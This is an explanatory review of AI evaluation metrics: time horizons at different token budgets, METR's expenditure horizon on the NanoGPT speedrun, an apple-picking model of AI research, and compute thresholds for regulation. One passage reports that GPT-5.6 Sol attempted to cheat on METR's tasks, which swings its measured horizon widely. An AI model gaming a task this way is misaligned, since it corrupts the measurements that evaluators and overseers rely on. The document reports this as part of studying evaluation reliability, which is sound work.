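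AISI estimated 80% horizons on its short cybersecurity tasks at two token budgets. At the current frontier, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Twenty times as many tokens therefore made the horizon six or seven times as long. If tokens were the only obstacle, the law relating tokens to human time would predict at least a twentyfold increase, so many of the remaining failures probably have other causes.

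The token budget also changes the trend. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons on these tasks, measured at 2.5 million tokens, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows about sixfold in a year. If the slope were 60% steeper, the horizon would double every 2.9 months and grow about 17-fold in a year.

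The steeper trend has several weak points. AISI fits it only to frontier models from a single year, so one strong release can move the slope a lot. Success rates are cut off at each token budget, and the small-budget rates may be too low if they come from the first part of longer runs. The newest models also fail very few tasks at large budgets. METR quotes AISI as saying that, without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high to calculate horizons. AISI's method adds a penalty to the logistic fit, which could strongly influence the result when there are so few failures.

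### How reliable the human yardstick is

The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reran METR's analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

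A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people is harder for AI at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A trend fitted to models whose horizons were growing through the 2-to-30-minute range could overstate later growth.

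For models with the longest horizons, the measured horizon may depend mainly on how the tester treats cheating. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The interval around the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable on the task suite it was using in May 2026.

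Benchmark tasks are also tidier than most work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived the extrapolations from scores on a general capability index, so the conversion may explain part of the gap. But METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse under human-style grading than under automatic scoring.

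### The expenditure horizon

A time horizon doesn't specify how much the agent may spend. In July 2026 METR proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget in dollars at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent achieves more, and above it the person does. Their curves of improvement against spending cross this way only if the agent's returns diminish faster than the person's.

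METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

METR based the human curve on two sources. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their records had taken 142 hours and produced a combined speed-up of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. An LLM that read the code changes estimated 10 hours per 1% across the contest. Its estimates for the six records were too low, so METR scaled the contest-wide figure up by 1.58, to about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

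The cost per 1% stayed surprisingly steady as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. The cost estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out most background thinking and the research papers that inspired some records. One contributor reported about 500 hours of thinking and discussion over the year.

Six models then tried to improve record 78, from March 2026, which trained in about 86 seconds. Each run could cost up to $10,000 over five days. Most of the money went to experiments, and METR thinks its setup encouraged waste by giving the agents constant access to processors.

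METR reran every solution that appeared to set a new best, at least 40 times each, to remove the winner's curse. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made a real gain of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, whereas $10,000 of human work would have bought about 4% at METR's rate. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's was good enough to adopt. Much of the rest was tuned so closely to the target loss that it would not help elsewhere.

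The horizons are very sensitive to the human cost:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

With the lowest cost, the order of the two models even reverses. The $14,400 figure exceeds the budget of any run, so it relies on extrapolating the agent's curve. The gains of 1% to 1.5% are more reliable because they don't depend on the human estimate.

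The starting point also matters. Record 78 already included some work by AI agents, which left less for new agents to find. METR also ran agents from a much older record but excluded the data because the models knew about later improvements. No model showed such knowledge on the main task.

### Later runs with newer models

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study did not include Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI company Prime Intellect has since tested all three on a different track of the speedrun, where agents try to reach the target loss in the fewest steps and may change only the optimizer (the rule that updates the model's weights), the initial weights and some training settings. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs across 18 models, with eight processors per run.

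The table shows each model's best run from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. The baseline needed 3,290 steps, and the human record is 2,600.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Fewest steps | Length of run in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 2.0 |
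| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 |

Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record, while GPT-5.5 closed 8%. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day and 284 over the next 7.7 days, so it kept improving, but more slowly. A one-day test would have ranked Sonnet 5 above Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.8 was ahead at the end.

These are the best of several runs of unequal length, which favours models that ran longer. GPT-5.5's short run is a particularly poor guide to its limit. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 worked for two weeks, using about 14,000 processor-hours, and both beat the human record at that time of 2,990 steps. Calculating an expenditure horizon from these results would require pricing the runs and estimating how much it costs a person to save each step on this track.

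All these agents worked alone, but most researchers use AI as an assistant. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that randomly assigned people either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 as an assistant and gave them eight hours to speed up a training script. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compares two assistants, so it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI.

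### The apple-picking model

If an agent beats a person at a budget of $1,000, it might seem that running it twice would beat $2,000 of human work. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why it may not. In their analogy, possible improvements are apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them, and an agent picks faster but can reach only the lowest share, λ. If $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are their picking rates, then

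$$\text{apples remaining} = \lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

The first term covers the low apples, which both the agent and people can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick. Suppose the agent can reach 20% of the apples and has a picking rate of 1 per $1,000, compared with 0.05 for a person. The table shows the share of apples picked.

| Budget | Agent alone | Person alone | Best mixture |
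|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 13% | 5% | 13% |
| $2,000 | 17% | 10% | 18% |
| $4,400 | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| $10,000 | 20% | 39% | 45% |

Doubling the agent's budget from $1,000 to $2,000 adds less than 5 points, because the first run has already taken most of what the agent can reach. The curves cross at $4,400, which is the expenditure horizon in this example. But it pays to switch to the person much earlier, at

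$$\bar{x}_A = \frac{1}{r_A}\ln\frac{\lambda(r_A-r_H)}{(1-\lambda)r_H}$$

or about $1,560 here. That is the point where another dollar buys the same gain from either. The agent's work up to then would have cost $3,440 from a person, so the agent saves about $1,880, which is far less than the horizon suggests.

The model implies that each new generation of agents gives a one-time jump in progress, after which progress returns to its old rate. Most other models of AI-assisted research predict a lasting acceleration. If the apples are improvements to AI itself, agents could still set off self-sustaining growth, but only if each gain in reach uncovers enough new apples to produce a larger gain in the next generation.

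METR's NanoGPT data partly fit the model. The steady human cost per 1% agrees with the model's assumption that a dollar of human work always removes the same fraction of the remaining apples, at least over the range METR measured. But the model predicts that the agent's curve flattens exponentially, while METR describes the curves of newer AI models as rising roughly with the logarithm of spending into the thousands of dollars. This would be explained if the low apples had different picking rates, just as varied problem difficulty turns exponential curves for single problems into a power law for a benchmark.

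The most doubtful assumption is that reach is fixed. An AI that very rarely proposes a deep idea can still find one with enough attempts, so λ may depend on the budget. The model also assumes that finding one improvement never reveals another, which seems unlikely in research, where human discoveries often open up routine work that agents can do. Finally, it leaves out people working with agents and limits on experiments, although experiments made up most of METR's agent costs.

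A direct test would start the same agent from several points with different amounts of earlier human and agent work. The model predicts that earlier agent work shortens the expenditure horizon and earlier human work does not. The test is hard to run because the agent must not know about improvements made after its starting point, and such knowledge spoiled METR's older starting point.

Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents of early 2026 were worth about a week of professional work on such problems, but elsewhere they estimate about a month. METR's largest horizon, $3,300, is about 22 hours of work at $150 an hour.

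### Which figure to report

Most forecasts can't use a whole curve, so they need a summary of it. The table compares two hypothetical agents. With $1, Agent A scores 50 and Agent B scores 40. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 10 points to A's score and 20 to B's. Human work that scores 70 costs $400.

| Summary figure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Score at $1 | 50 | 40 |
| Score at $100 | 70 | 80 |
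| Cost of scoring 55 | $3.20 | $5.60 |
| Cost of scoring 70 | $100 | $32 |
| Points per tenfold increase in cost | 10 | 20 |
| Human cost of scoring 70, divided by agent cost | 4 | 13 |

The score at a fixed cost is enough when the curves have flattened by that cost. The cost of reaching a fixed score works well when newer models reach the same scores at lower cost, but it is undefined for a model that never reaches that score. The slope is useful for extrapolation if the curve keeps its shape, but it doesn't show how high the score is.

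The ratio between the agent's cost and a person's is easier to apply to other tasks than the agent's cost alone. METR notes that the ratio can still be used when agents beat people at every budget, whereas the expenditure horizon then has no finite value. The ratio is the same at every target score only if the human and agent curves differ by a constant factor in cost.

For pass-or-fail tasks, the cost per success depends on the token cap the tester sets for each run. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that as the cap rises, this cost first falls because more runs succeed, then rises because the extra tokens go to runs that will fail anyway. The cap with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for a tester who can start a new run after a failure.

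### Success probability on an open research problem

Research problems rarely have a score, but one can still plot the probability of solving them. METR cites OpenAI, which in May 2026 published its model's chance of solving the Erdős unit-distance problem at different amounts of test-time compute. The problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and OpenAI's model had disproved a central conjecture about it.

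A curve of success rate against cost per attempt shows how much to spend on each attempt. In a hypothetical case, a $100 attempt succeeds 1% of the time and a $1,000 attempt succeeds 20% of the time. The expected cost of a solution is then $10,000 with the cheaper attempts and $5,000 with the more expensive ones. A test limited to $100 would make the problem look nearly impossible.

However, the unit-distance curve is weak evidence about other open problems, because OpenAI chose the problem after a model had solved it. Forecasting how many open problems a larger budget would solve requires curves for a list of problems chosen beforehand, including those the model never solves.

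### Publishing scores against compute

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Noam Brown (not the Brown of the 2024 repeated-sampling study) argues that single scores hide trends in both capability and safety. He proposes that evaluators publish performance against compute, and that companies account for realistic high-compute use in their preparedness frameworks, which tie safety measures to what a model can do.

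AISI takes a similar position. It notes that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could put it over a threshold in a risk assessment. The main objection is the cost of measuring a reliable curve, which takes many tasks and several runs of each, although a run in AISI's earlier cybersecurity tests cost only about $10 on average at a limit of 50 million tokens. METR also points out that a single score is fine where the curve is flat. A few runs at one large budget would show whether the curve is still rising, and would therefore catch most of the cases where a single score misleads, for much less money.

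### Training-compute thresholds

Some proposals for regulating AI depend on how much compute developers use to train a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published by Forethought, examines how AI governance would change if developers scaled up inference instead of training.

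Ord gives two reasons such thresholds might fail. A developer could stay under the limit and give the finished model far more compute when it answers. Or the developer could use that compute to produce high-quality answers, train a better model of similar size on them, and repeat the process.

Fernando Ruiloba Portilla replied to both arguments in August 2026 in an essay for a MIRI fellowship, which doesn't necessarily reflect the institute's views. On the first, he finds that extra inference compute has diminishing returns in every period he examines, and that models trained with more compute score higher at any token budget. At his exchange rate, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times the inference compute to perform as well. If that rate held across a larger gap, making a 10²⁴ model perform like a 10²⁷ one would take about 16,000 times the inference compute.

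The exchange rate is less certain than it looks. In the essay's example, a set of difficult science questions, models at the higher training level needed 111,300 tokens and those with a tenth of the training needed 1.6 million. That factor of 14 would reduce the 16,000 to about 3,000. The plateaus also come mostly from question-and-answer benchmarks with a maximum score, and AISI found that curves were still rising on longer tasks. So the evidence supports the view that inference is an inefficient substitute for training, but not that its gains have a fixed limit.

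The essay finds that the preconditions for Ord's second argument are in place. Developers increasingly train smaller models on more data, which makes inference cheap, and the cost of running one common set of benchmarks has fallen at a median rate of about 73-fold a year. Public data don't show whether developers already run the cycle. The essay concludes that thresholds remain useful but should allow for the capability that inference can add.

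Ord has also argued that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, mainly teaches models to make good use of longer outputs, so its benefits come with a lasting rise in the cost of every answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast, and that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning. Falling costs are a concern for thresholds because a test-time budget that only a large company can afford this year may be cheap a few years later. A model that was safe to release at today's prices may then do much more in the hands of ordinary users.
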